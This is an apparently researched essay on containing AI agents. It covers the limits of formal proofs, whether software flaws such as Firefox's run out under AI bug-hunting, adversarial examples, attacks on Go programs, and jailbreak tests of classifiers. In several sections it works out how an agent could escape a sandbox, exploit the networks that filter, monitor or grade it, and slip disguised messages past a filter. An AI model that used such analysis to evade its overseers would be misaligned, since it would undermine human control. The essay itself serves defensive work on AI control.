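The critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that anyone can extend proofs beyond the computer. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives five reasons why proofs won't protect us from the main AI threats in the near term:

- A proof is about symbols, and any description of the physical world in symbols is only an approximation.
- The most serious threats are too complicated to model.
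- Nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail.
- AI won't help much with the modelling until it is already superintelligent, which would be too late.
- Someone who has a proof about a machine still has to establish that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof.

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, illustrates the first point. Engineers used a verification tool to make sure that faults in the code wouldn't cause the lander to fail. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. If we treat the causes as separate, perfect software would be well worth having, but it would only reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

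Dickson considers a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products can't harm anyone. He thinks the proof would require simulating several years in the life of a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

A reader's reply on the same page accuses Dickson of attacking a stronger proposal than anyone had made. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested machines that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, which is a much narrower claim than saying no product could do harm. A machine could check against a list without simulating anyone's body. But it would miss a dangerous virus that wasn't on the list, and an optimiser might well design one.

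Others accept most of Dickson's points but think the need for proofs will grow as adversaries become more capable, and that AI will become much better at mathematics in the same period. They see the low use of formal verification among engineers today as only weak evidence about what engineers could do with much better tools and stronger reasons to use it. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a middle position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one method among many, but thinks many papers "substantially over-claim".

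Dickson's argument weakens proofs about an enclosure less than proofs about harm. To prove that a program can't open a network connection, an engineer needs a model of the computer but not of the human body. Checking that the real machine matches the one in the proof is also easier for a company that contains its own agent than for someone using a chatbot over the internet, because the company can inspect its machines and control which software they run, although it still has to trust the chips it bought. Once the agent's output goes to people, however, Dickson's objections apply in full.

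### Proofs written by AI

Dickson agrees that AI will probably help with finding proofs, and it has already begun to. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, from which ordinary language models had to write both a program and a proof that it was correct. The success rate depended heavily on the language:

| Language | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

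These are success rates for separate tasks, so we can't infer from them how much less work it would take to verify a whole kernel. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes a larger example. The organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer, into Lean. It proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

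The theorem is that D(C(x)) = x for every file x, where C compresses and D decompresses. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything, which shows how much can depend on the specification. The theorem also applies only to files that C produced, whereas an attacker would probably send D a file that C could never produce. The team would have to think of further theorems to cover such files, and then prove them.

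David Dalrymple, who led the work on guaranteed-safe AI, directed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme until 2026. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), he suggests that a proof checker could be a good grader for training AI because it is much harder to game than a set of tests. A program can pass the tests by handling only the cases in them, while a proof has to cover every case. But the program that leaves files unchanged would also earn full marks from a proof checker, which checks only that a program meets its specification, not that the specification captures what people want.

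The software that checks proofs also becomes a target. ARIA expects AI systems that search for proofs to "relentlessly find" any flaws in it, because a flaw could let a false proof through. ARIA therefore lists verified proof checkers among the projects it would like to fund.

### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's programme is the largest test so far of whether AI can make proofs practical. It began in 2024, aiming to show that AI could run systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools because general AI models had improved faster than expected. She adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

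ARIA also cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications and decided to start with cybersecurity. It didn't attribute this to the difficulty of modelling the world, so the change doesn't confirm Dickson's argument. But the programme's main demonstrations will now be about software, where proofs already had the best record, so they will provide less evidence about the harder cases.

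ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists total funding of £59 million, of which £22 million is for eight new cybersecurity projects. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. In the call for proposals, ARIA planned for teams of two to four people to work in eight-week cycles. Each team would build and verify a component for six weeks, and an independent team would attack it in the seventh.

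Four people working for six weeks do a little under half a person-year of work. To verify something as large as seL4 in one cycle, they would have to work nearly 60 times as fast as its developers did, although they could start with smaller components and build on them. ARIA set 1 September 2026 as the start date, so the attackers' first reports would arrive in late October at the earliest. The programme ends in late 2027.

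## Whether software flaws run out

Most barriers around AI agents are ordinary software that nobody has proved correct. Virtual machines, operating systems and network filters all have flaws, which both defenders and attackers can look for. If defenders find nearly all the flaws first, a capable agent will have little to exploit. If there are practically endless flaws, each patch removes only one of the agent's many options. Security researchers were debating whether flaws run out long before AI could look for them.

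### The dispute over depletion

Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) questioned whether the effort people put into finding flaws was making software any safer. If a release has a fixed stock of flaws and every patch removes one, discoveries should become rarer as the stock shrinks. In the simplest model Rescorla used, the expected rate of discovery at time t is:

rate = N·b·e^(−bt)

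Here N is the number of flaws at release and b measures how quickly people find them. With 100 flaws and b = 0.2 a year, people would at first find flaws at a rate of 20 a year, falling to about 7 a year after five years. If the rate doesn't fall, the model gives no finite estimate of N.

Rescorla studied four operating systems and couldn't rule out that flaws were being discovered at a constant rate. Discoveries became rarer in only one of the four, and other factors might have caused that decline.

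He also asked when it is worth publishing a flaw along with its patch. Publication helps attackers, because many users take months to install patches. Let p be the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, Cpriv the cost of attacks while the flaw is secret, and Cpub the cost of attacks after publication. Publishing reduces the expected cost only if:

p(Cpriv + Cpub) > Cpub

If Cpriv is 5 and Cpub is 10, publishing is worthwhile only if p is above two-thirds. With a very large stock of flaws, p would be tiny, because two people searching at random would seldom find the same one. But if users patched so quickly that Cpub fell to 1, the threshold would drop to about 17%.

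Two years later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter reached a different result for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritised security. They traced each of 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years to the version that introduced it. The first version they studied already contained 87 of them. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

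The decline was slow, though. Half of the reported old flaws had taken more than two and a half years to be found. Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end of the study, which would leave about 42. They had no measure of how hard people were searching, so some of the decline could have come from a loss of interest.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. They found that both had become less vulnerable, although newer developers didn't necessarily write safer code.

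In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL that could leak private data from servers. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), by the end of 2016 the developers were making three times as many changes a month, and 91 vulnerabilities had been found and fixed. A low count may only mean that a project's developers haven't looked very hard, according to the same study. Before Heartbleed, someone who judged OpenSSL by its reported flaws could have thought it safer than it was.

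### How often two searchers find the same flaw

A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits* (2017), by the research organisation RAND, studied zero-days that people had found and kept secret. These lasted an average of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5 years. The Intercept (2017) reported that severe flaws were no more likely than minor ones to get a quick fix.

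RAND also found that after a year, outsiders had discovered only about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile. This supports Rescorla's doubts, because a defender who seldom finds the attacker's flaws can patch many others without hindering the attacker. But RAND's figures did not match the experience of one exploit seller, who told Motherboard for *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average zero-day lasted about one year and the longest about three.

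The overlap between two searches can also help to estimate how many flaws exist. Suppose two people search independently and each finds 20 flaws, with only one in common. Each has found a twentieth of the other's flaws, which suggests that each has found about a twentieth of all the flaws, for a total of about 400. If they tend to look in the same places, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

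### When more searching helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model what happens when both sides search harder. Let N be the number of flaws, and let A and D be the attacker's and defender's effort, measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The expected number of flaws that the attacker knows and the defender doesn't is:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

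The first part of the formula is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the fraction the defender has missed. The table applies the formula to a program with 300 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 30 | 27 |
| 75 | about 56 |
| 150 | 75 |
| 225 | about 56 |
| 270 | 27 |
| 297 | about 3 |
| 300 | 0 |

At first, extra effort helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side has found half the flaws, further effort helps the defender, because few flaws remain that only the attacker could know. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a border wall. A half-finished wall is much less than half as useful as a complete one, because invaders can go round it.

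Rescorla's pessimism and a more optimistic view could therefore both be right, at different levels of effort. When people had to search for flaws by hand, they may have been near the top of the table. AI could move both attackers and defenders down it, although Garfinkel and Dafoe expected the short-term effect to be ambiguous.

In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws during the search, and each unit of effort is equally productive until the flaws run out. The last assumption favours the defender if the remaining flaws are the hardest to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern still holds when later flaws are harder to find, but reaching the point where the defender benefits could take much more effort.

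### Firefox in 2026

Firefox is a good test of whether flaws run out. Its developer, Mozilla, has years of experience finding them, and the browser runs each website in its own sandbox, much as an operator might confine an agent.

In early 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search nearly 6,000 of Firefox's source files. It sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks (Axios, *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026). Of these, 22 described security-sensitive bugs, 14 of them of high severity (The Next Web, *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*). Mozilla fixed the 22 in Firefox 148. It then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, which led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150, released in April.

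*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that between the two searches, Mozilla's engineers built a system that lets a model write and run tests to check whether a suspected flaw is real. This system also found many flaws with Opus 4.6, so we can't attribute the whole increase from 22 to 271 to Mythos.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Of the 152 bugs besides the 271, outsiders reported 41. The other 111 came in roughly equal parts from Mythos (with fixes in other releases), from other models, and from older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old.

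Not every flaw lets an agent escape. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, but it usually doesn't check whether a flaw can be exploited, and assumes that any serious memory error might be. An attacker also generally has to combine several flaws, for example one to take over the process that displays a website and another to escape from its sandbox.

One earlier change to Firefox's design worked especially well. Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox several times through the same type of weakness, so Mozilla changed the design to block that type of attack instead of fixing each case separately. The logs of the AI searches showed many attempts to escape this way, and the new design stopped them, but the models found other escapes.

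### Whether the yield is falling

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published with Firefox 150, claims that defects are finite and that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all". Attackers used to benefit from flaws that automated tools missed, because they could spend months looking for one. If AI makes these flaws easy to find, that advantage shrinks. Mozilla hadn't seen any flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It attributes this to Firefox's modular design, which lets people reason about one part at a time.

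The number of flaws can be finite and still very large, and in May Mozilla acknowledged that it hadn't yet found all of Firefox's. Mozilla's other observation covers only the flaws that AI had found so far. A stronger model might find flaws that no person would have noticed, as in Yudkowsky's air conditioner example.

If software flaws are running out, later searches should find fewer of them, even with stronger models. The available counts don't clearly show such a decline. In July Mozilla (2026) listed 63 entries in its security advisory for Firefox 153, compared with 41 for Firefox 150. But in each list, three entries covered groups of bugs. The three for Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs in total, while the later advisory doesn't give the size of its groups, so we can't compare the totals.

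In late October, TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reported 167 security fixes in Firefox 159 and credited OpenAI's tools with helping to find them. The total was much lower than April's, but Mozilla had started to release new versions more often. Firefox took about three months to go from version 150 to 153, and only slightly longer to go from 153 to 159. One release isn't enough to establish a monthly rate, but if Firefox 159 was typical, Mozilla was fixing something over 300 security bugs a month, which is less than in April but more than ten times the rate in 2025.

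New models were also still finding flaws that earlier searches had missed or that developers had since added. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its cybersecurity model had found 81 flaws in Firefox. Some of these may be among the 167.

In the same month, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) wrote in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that many recent releases had contained more security fixes. They also warned that published counts are an unreliable measure of security, partly because companies don't have to list flaws they find themselves. Mozilla had just started listing each internally discovered memory flaw separately, which makes its advisories longer even if the number of flaws stays the same.

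About six months after the Mythos search, there was no clear sign that Firefox was running out of flaws. Mozilla could still be right, because stronger models and greater effort can keep the number of flaws found high even as the number remaining falls. A better test would be to search the same version repeatedly with the same model and the same amount of computing power, then see whether a stronger model finds many more.

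### How many flaws can remain

The average number of remaining flaws can be low while the chance of an escape is still high. Suppose a barrier has 300 flaws, any one of which would let an agent out. The defender has a 99% chance of finding and fixing each flaw, and the agent has a one-half chance of finding each flaw that remains. The chance that a particular flaw lets the agent out is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that at least one does is:

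1 − (1 − 0.005)³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

On average only three flaws remain, but the agent needs just one. The table shows how the result changes with the defender's success rate. The last column is for an agent that must get through two independent barriers of this kind.

| Chance of fixing each flaw | Average number left in a barrier | Agent escapes one barrier | Agent escapes two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
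| 99% | 3 | about 78% | about 60% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | about 14% | about 2% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | about 1.5% | about 0.02% |

Raising the share of flaws the defender finds from 90% to 99% removes 27 flaws on average but leaves the agent with a good chance of escape. Reaching 99.99% removes only about three more flaws but reduces the chance of escape by much more. A second barrier also helps much more once the defender has found nearly all the flaws.

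Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, believes that defenders can now get this far. Jacobs quotes him in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* as saying that, as far as Mozilla can tell, automated methods cover "the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs". But defenders can't directly measure the share of flaws they have found, because they don't know how many there were.

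### When both sides use the same model

The calculation assumed that the agent's discoveries were independent of the defender's. If both use the same model, they will probably tend to find the same flaws. This helps the defender, who can fix them before the agent runs. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that automated tools might make discoveries more alike.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of finding each of 200 flaws every time it searches, and no chance of finding the other 100. If the defender uses it for five independent searches and fixes everything it finds, the chance that any of the 200 remains is about 0.2%. An agent based on the same model then has almost no chance of escaping, even though the barrier still has 100 flaws.

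A stronger agent might find flaws that a weaker one missed. If 100 such flaws remained and it had an independent 1% chance of finding each, it would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. One model can therefore stop finding flaws in a barrier while a better model still finds more.

This is a problem for a company that has just trained its most capable model. The company can search the barrier for flaws with its previous model, but the new model may find some that the old one couldn't. In Firefox, for example, Mythos found hundreds of flaws after Opus 4.6 had already searched much of the code, although Mozilla's better tools were part of the reason. The company could also search with the new model, but it would have to contain the model during the search and trust it to report everything it found.

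The amount of searching also matters. An agent with the defender's model but a thousand times as many attempts could find flaws that the defender missed by chance. Operators of a contained agent have an advantage because they decide how much computing power it gets and can use more for their own searches.

### New flaws and late patches

Software also gains flaws as developers change it. Of the 140 flaws in Ozment and Schechter's study, 53 were introduced after the first version. Suppose developers add 10 flaws a month, and a search at the end of each month finds and fixes 90% of the flaws present. The number of flaws will settle at about 11 before each search and about one after it. If each search finds and fixes only half, the number will settle at 20 before and 10 after.

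The stock of flaws never reaches zero in either case. Even just after the 90% search, an agent with a 50% chance of finding each remaining flaw would find at least one about 43% of the time. Mozilla plans to search each change as developers add it, so that fewer flaws reach users. It also warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that flaws might then multiply at least as fast as AI can find them.

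Finding a flaw protects users only once someone has fixed it and they have installed the fix. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, but Jacobs reports Holley's concern that many open-source projects, some of which depend on a single volunteer, have neither access to the best models nor enough people to deal with the flaws those models find. A sandbox built partly from such projects may be no safer than the project with the fewest maintainers.

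Installing patches quickly matters more as AI gets better at exploiting known flaws. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the kernel of Linux, the operating system most servers run, and had developed 948 working exploits that gave a program more privileges than it should have. An agent with this ability could attack a system through a flaw that developers had already fixed if the system's operators hadn't yet installed the patch.

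A company that contains its own agent has an easier task than a browser maker in some respects. It can patch its own machines before it starts the agent, without waiting for millions of users to update. A sandbox also needs fewer new features than a browser, so the company can stop changing most of the code and keep searching the same version for flaws, as long as it still installs security fixes. But even a sandbox with flawless code won't contain an agent if someone connects the sandbox to the wrong network.

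## Whether neural networks can be made hard to exploit

An operator who has fixed every flaw in a sandbox's code may still rely on neural networks to contain an agent. One network might filter the agent's messages, another might monitor its actions for signs of an escape, and a third might grade its work. The agent chooses much of these networks' input, so they need to work even on the inputs that suit the agent best. Programmers can repair an ordinary program by rewriting the faulty lines, but a network usually has no faulty line to rewrite, because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers that training has adjusted together.

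### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Researchers have studied these mostly with images. CIFAR-10, a standard test set, contains colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and aeroplanes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. In the most common robustness test on CIFAR-10, an attacker may change each number by up to 8, which usually leaves the picture looking much the same.

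Small changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by either +1 or −1, adds up the results and outputs "cat" if the total is above some threshold. If we move every number up or down by 8 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 440. An attacker who knows the signs can make every change push the total in the same direction, moving it by 3,072 × 8, or about 24,600, which is 55 times as far. Real networks are much more complicated, but the same kind of calculation works on them.

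*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports that an ordinary network classified 97.88% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its accuracy fell to zero or almost zero under the strongest attacks.

### Training against the worst case

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network practises on altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as a contest between an attacker and a defender:

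minθ E[ maxδ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and δ is a change to the image from the set S of permitted changes. The loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is, and θ is the network's parameters. The attacker picks the change that maximises the loss. The defender picks the parameters that minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over all images (E). Ordinary training leaves out the attacker and minimises the loss on the unchanged image x.

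In practice, training alternates between the two sides:

1. Take a training image and alter it at random within the permitted range.
2. Calculate which way to move each number to increase the loss, and move it a little.
3. Pull back any number that has moved too far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often ten times in all.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image.

With ten repeats, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

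If the loss were small for the worst permitted change to every image, no permitted attack could succeed. But nobody can try every change, so the network trains against the worst one the search finds. To see how much the search was missing, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The searches ended at very similar losses. This suggests that much worse changes are hard to find by this method, though the researchers acknowledge that some could exist.

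### Progress on CIFAR-10

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10 in 2017. By 2023 the best published figure was about 71%, and in 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.71%. *MeanSparse* (2024) then raised their network's score to 75.28% by modifying it after training. The modified network still ranked first among the 98 compared in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* in July 2026, although none was newer than 2024. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the leading networks still depend on adversarial training.

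| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* | 97.88% | about 0% |
| Average of Bunzel's 98 robust networks | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| *MeanSparse* | 93.63% | 75.28% |

Most of the later figures come from the *RobustBench* leaderboard, which tests every network with the same set of automated attacks. These attacks exposed more failures than almost all of the defence designers' own published evaluations. An attack tailored to a particular network might expose more failures, so the best network's score of 75.28% is an upper limit on its robustness.

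Robust networks also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them. The best network without adversarial training gets 99.5% of unaltered images right, while the most robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Some of this gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust networks were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. In a filter, these extra mistakes would include false alarms.

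An accuracy of 75% is worse for containment than it sounds, because an agent may be able to choose which input to disguise. Suppose getting any one of ten images past a filter would serve the agent's purpose equally well. If each image has an independent 24.72% chance of being one the filter misclassifies under attack, there is a 94% chance that at least one will get through.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

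Networks might be easy to fool only because they aren't yet good enough at their tasks. Go is a good test of this idea because the best programs play far better than any person. Each side can only make legal moves, and a program learns by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat it. If skill made networks robust, we would expect these programs to be hard to exploit.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary couldn't read KataGo's parameters, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its move.

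The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to end the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

But a new adversary trained against the patched program found a different weakness. KataGo misjudged large groups of its own stones that formed a ring, and the adversary captured them. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

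This adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3% of games against the unpatched version searching 4,096 positions a move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions a move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, a Go program that beats professionals. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

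### Three ways to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack had already begun. By May 2023, the adversary lost every game against a new version that searched 32 positions a move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same version, even though that version now searched 4,096 positions a move.

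Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others on later versions of KataGo. The table compares the original adversary's win rate with that of a new adversary trained against the defended program. The numbers in brackets show how many positions the defended program searched per move.

| Defence | Original adversary | New adversary |
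|---|---|---|
| None | 97% (4,096) | – |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent at most | 42% (65,536) |
| A different type of network | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

The developer added more practice positions in February 2024, including some from the new adversaries, but another adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version when it searched 65,536 positions a move. A further adversary, which started from a less specialised one, found a weakness unrelated to rings. After using 6% as much computation as KataGo, it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version searching 512 positions a move.

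For the second defence, the researchers imitated an arms race. They trained KataGo against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries. But a separate adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions and was trained with less than 5% of the program's training computation, won 81% of games against it when the program searched 512 positions a move. That adversary used a slightly different form of the ring attack. People find the variations similar and equally easy to defend against, so the program had learned to resist particular rings but not the ring attack in general.

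The third defence tested whether the type of network was to blame. KataGo's network analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but still lost to the ring attack. They now suspect the training method, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never face a strategy that its copies don't use.

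In the nine rounds, training adversaries to find attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. But a defender has to do both, because it can't train against an attack that it hasn't seen.

A program can therefore have either high skill or low exploitability without the other. Bowling and colleagues computed a poker program with almost no exploitability, using a method that steadily reduces how much a player could have gained by acting differently. KataGo instead learned by imitating its own best play. Wang and colleagues suggest adapting methods like the poker one to Go, though they are hard to apply to games with so many positions. The Go results are strong evidence against relying on skill alone, but they don't rule out a training method that could produce a robust network.

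### Classifiers that guard language models

A jailbreak gets a language model to give an answer its developers meant to block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes networks that guard against jailbreaks by checking text for dangerous content, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained the networks partly on jailbreak attempts that other programs generated, so the method has something in common with adversarial training.

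Anthropic tested the classifiers by offering payment for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. It gave the testers ten such questions and told them how the system was built. The paper estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and concludes that the classifiers defended against universal jailbreaks.

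If the average time to find a universal jailbreak is h hours, and each hour of work is equally likely to succeed, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−T/h). With T = 4,720:

| Average time to find a jailbreak | Chance that testers find none |
|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | about 1% |
| 5,000 hours | about 39% |
| 10,000 hours | about 62% |

A test of this length with no successes would therefore be good evidence that a universal jailbreak takes well over 1,000 hours to find, but we still wouldn't know whether one takes 5,000 hours or doesn't exist. Five thousand hours is a long time for a person working alone, but a thousand copies of an AI agent, each working at a person's speed, would do that much work in five hours.

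The standard of success is also better suited to preventing misuse than to containment. Someone who wants to make a weapon probably needs answers to many questions, so a partial jailbreak may not help them much, whereas an agent that wants to get one instruction past a filter needs to succeed only once.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer version of the system and a similar test with eight questions. The developers first recorded how much detail an unguarded model gave, then used a language model to score the testers' answers against that standard. They also asked testers how long each attempt took to develop, which directly measures effort. The grader is itself a neural network, so its mistakes could affect the result.

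### Vulnerable helpers

FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit whose researchers worked on both Go studies, argues that weaknesses like these threaten most plans for making advanced AI do what its designers intend. Its paper *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) distinguishes a main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems that train or check the main system. If the main system can exploit its helpers, they may approve behaviour they were supposed to prevent. FAR.AI gives subjective ratings of the risk, some of which appear below.

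| Job of the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the main system during training | Medium | High | High |
| Helping people supervise work they can't judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Providing behaviour to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditing the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The risk is highest when the main system is trained on the helper's score, because training reinforces any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour the helper scores highly by mistake. The main system doesn't need to be clever to exploit these mistakes. Programs that generate adversarial images, for example, are far simpler than the networks they fool.

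An auditor that only checks the finished system is safer, since its verdict doesn't shape the training directly. But FAR.AI expects companies to be reluctant to abandon an expensive system after it fails one check. They would probably change the training and test it again. If a company tests 50 dangerous versions, and each has an independent 2% chance of passing the audit, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

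Adversarial examples could also be reassuring, because a system that makes such foolish mistakes is unlikely to take over the world. FAR.AI accepts that they are some evidence that very powerful AI is further away, but replies that the danger comes from the main system, not from the helper that is supposed to check it. The main system can be highly capable even if the helper makes foolish mistakes.

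In March 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would make AI systems hard to exploit before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It counts the problem as solved if nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller failures remain. An early solution could come from a new idea or from gradual progress as AI becomes more capable. A later one could come from stronger economic incentives and from AI that makes the research cheaper. FAR.AI also thinks defenders could eventually gain the advantage, as they did in cryptography. However, filters for harmful messages lack the exact definition of success that ciphers have.

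### More computing power

Defenders could try to make networks harder to exploit by using more computation to train them. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of data to see how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 improves with computation. They predict that this accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%. Training their best network took over 10²¹ operations. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024.

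The limit of 90% comes partly from the test. When three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images that their network had got wrong, they often misclassified the images too, because the changes had made a horse, for example, look like something else. If people got all the other images right, their accuracy would be about 90%. Leaving out the misleading images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, still far below the estimated 96.46% for people. But the attacks were designed to fool the network, so these results don't measure how well people would resist attacks designed to fool them.

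More computation while a network is in use can also make it harder to exploit. After the nine rounds of attack and defence, the separate adversary's success against KataGo fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move instead of 512. Extra search helped less against the last adversary in the series, which still won 42% of games against a search 16 times as large. A defender can't know in advance how much extra search will help against the attacker it faces.

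### Refusing and limiting attempts

Unlike the image classifiers in these tests, a filter can refuse anything doubtful, and the operator can shut the agent down after a single suspicious message. Suppose a filter catches each disguised message 75% of the time. An agent with ten independent attempts would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one through. If the operator stops the agent the first time the filter catches it, the agent has to succeed on its first attempt, so its chance falls to 25%.

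But false alarms stop the agent too. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, an agent that sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. An operator who wanted the agent to finish its work would feel pressure to ignore some alarms, which would allow the agent more attempts.

Limits on attempts also work only if the agent can't practise elsewhere. The Go adversaries trained on a copy of KataGo, so a limit on official games wouldn't have stopped them. Wang and colleagues' adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other superhuman programs that it had never played. Keeping a filter secret from the agent therefore makes attacks much less reliable. But the Go expert needed only a few games of trial and error to adapt the strategy and win frequently against one of those programs, so even a few attempts can be too many.

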